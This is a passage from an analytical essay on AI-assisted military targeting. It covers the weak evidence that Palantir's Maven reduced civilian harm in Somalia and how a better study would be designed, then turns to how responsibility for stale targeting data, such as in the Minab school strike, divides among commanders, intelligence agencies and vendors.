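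The figures cannot rule out a benefit either, because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified. If it had aided 50 of the 153 strikes and halved the risk of civilian harm in those, from 20% to 10%, the overall share of strikes that harmed civilians would have fallen only to about 17%. The looser rules could easily have hidden a change that small. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that civilian harm did not visibly fall when Maven arrived, so anyone who claims that Maven protected civilians in Somalia needs other evidence.

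A better study would need a record of which strikes used AI and for what. Researchers would need about 200 strikes with the software and 200 similar ones without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%. The Somalia campaign had too few strikes for that, but the Iran campaign had enough. Researchers would also have to match the two groups by target type, location and urgency, because commanders may use the software more for urgent targets in cities than for isolated depots.

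Outcome data also depends on someone investigating what happened. In August 2026, in a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Without such reports, a database might record both strikes as successes, since video from an aircraft seldom shows who was inside a building.

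Forces should record the expected civilian harm before each strike and the actual harm afterwards in the same terms. If the software predicted 50 civilian deaths across 200 strikes and investigators found 120, commanders would know that its estimates were far too low, even if they didn't know why.

### Who answers for bad data

Commanders, intelligence agencies and vendors can each make a partly convincing case that someone else is to blame for a false record. A commander can't personally verify 1,000 targets and has to trust the agencies that supply them. But the law places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a commander controls the pace and can hold back a target whose record is old. The commander's defence is weakest if, as CNN's sources claim, senior officers ignored warnings about the age of the intelligence.

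An intelligence agency can argue that it supplies an entry and doesn't decide to attack, and that targeting staff have to check the entry against current evidence. That argument is fair if the entry had been wrong for only a week, but much less convincing if it had been wrong for a decade, because the agency had the clearest duty to correct it.

Palantir's contracts reportedly support its position that the customer is responsible for the data. However, a vendor helps decide whether the age of a record appears on screen and knows which checks its software doesn't make. If users wrongly believe the software flags old records, the vendor should correct them. A contract could require the screen to display "record age not checked" until such a check exists.

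American law gives vendors considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition gives vendors a good reason to disclose their software's limits in writing. If the government approves only vague specifications, the vendor's protection may be weaker, but this would probably not help the families of people killed abroad, who face other legal barriers.

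The Senate draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not specify which human is responsible. Responsibility could fall on the last person to press a button, who often has the least time and information. The broader ethical principles in Directive 3000.09 make personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it. On that reading, an official who approved a system without asking about its data would share the blame with the officer who used it.

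Each party should be held responsible for what it could have changed. For Minab, the agency would answer for the label and Central Command for using it without a current image. The vendor would answer for what it told users about the software's checks, and senior leaders for the loss of staff who might have found the school. When blame is divided this way, everyone may accept a share and nobody face consequences. To prevent that, one named person should sign for each step, including any decision to strike a target despite an expired record. Dividing responsibility need not delay compensation, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever office made the mistake.
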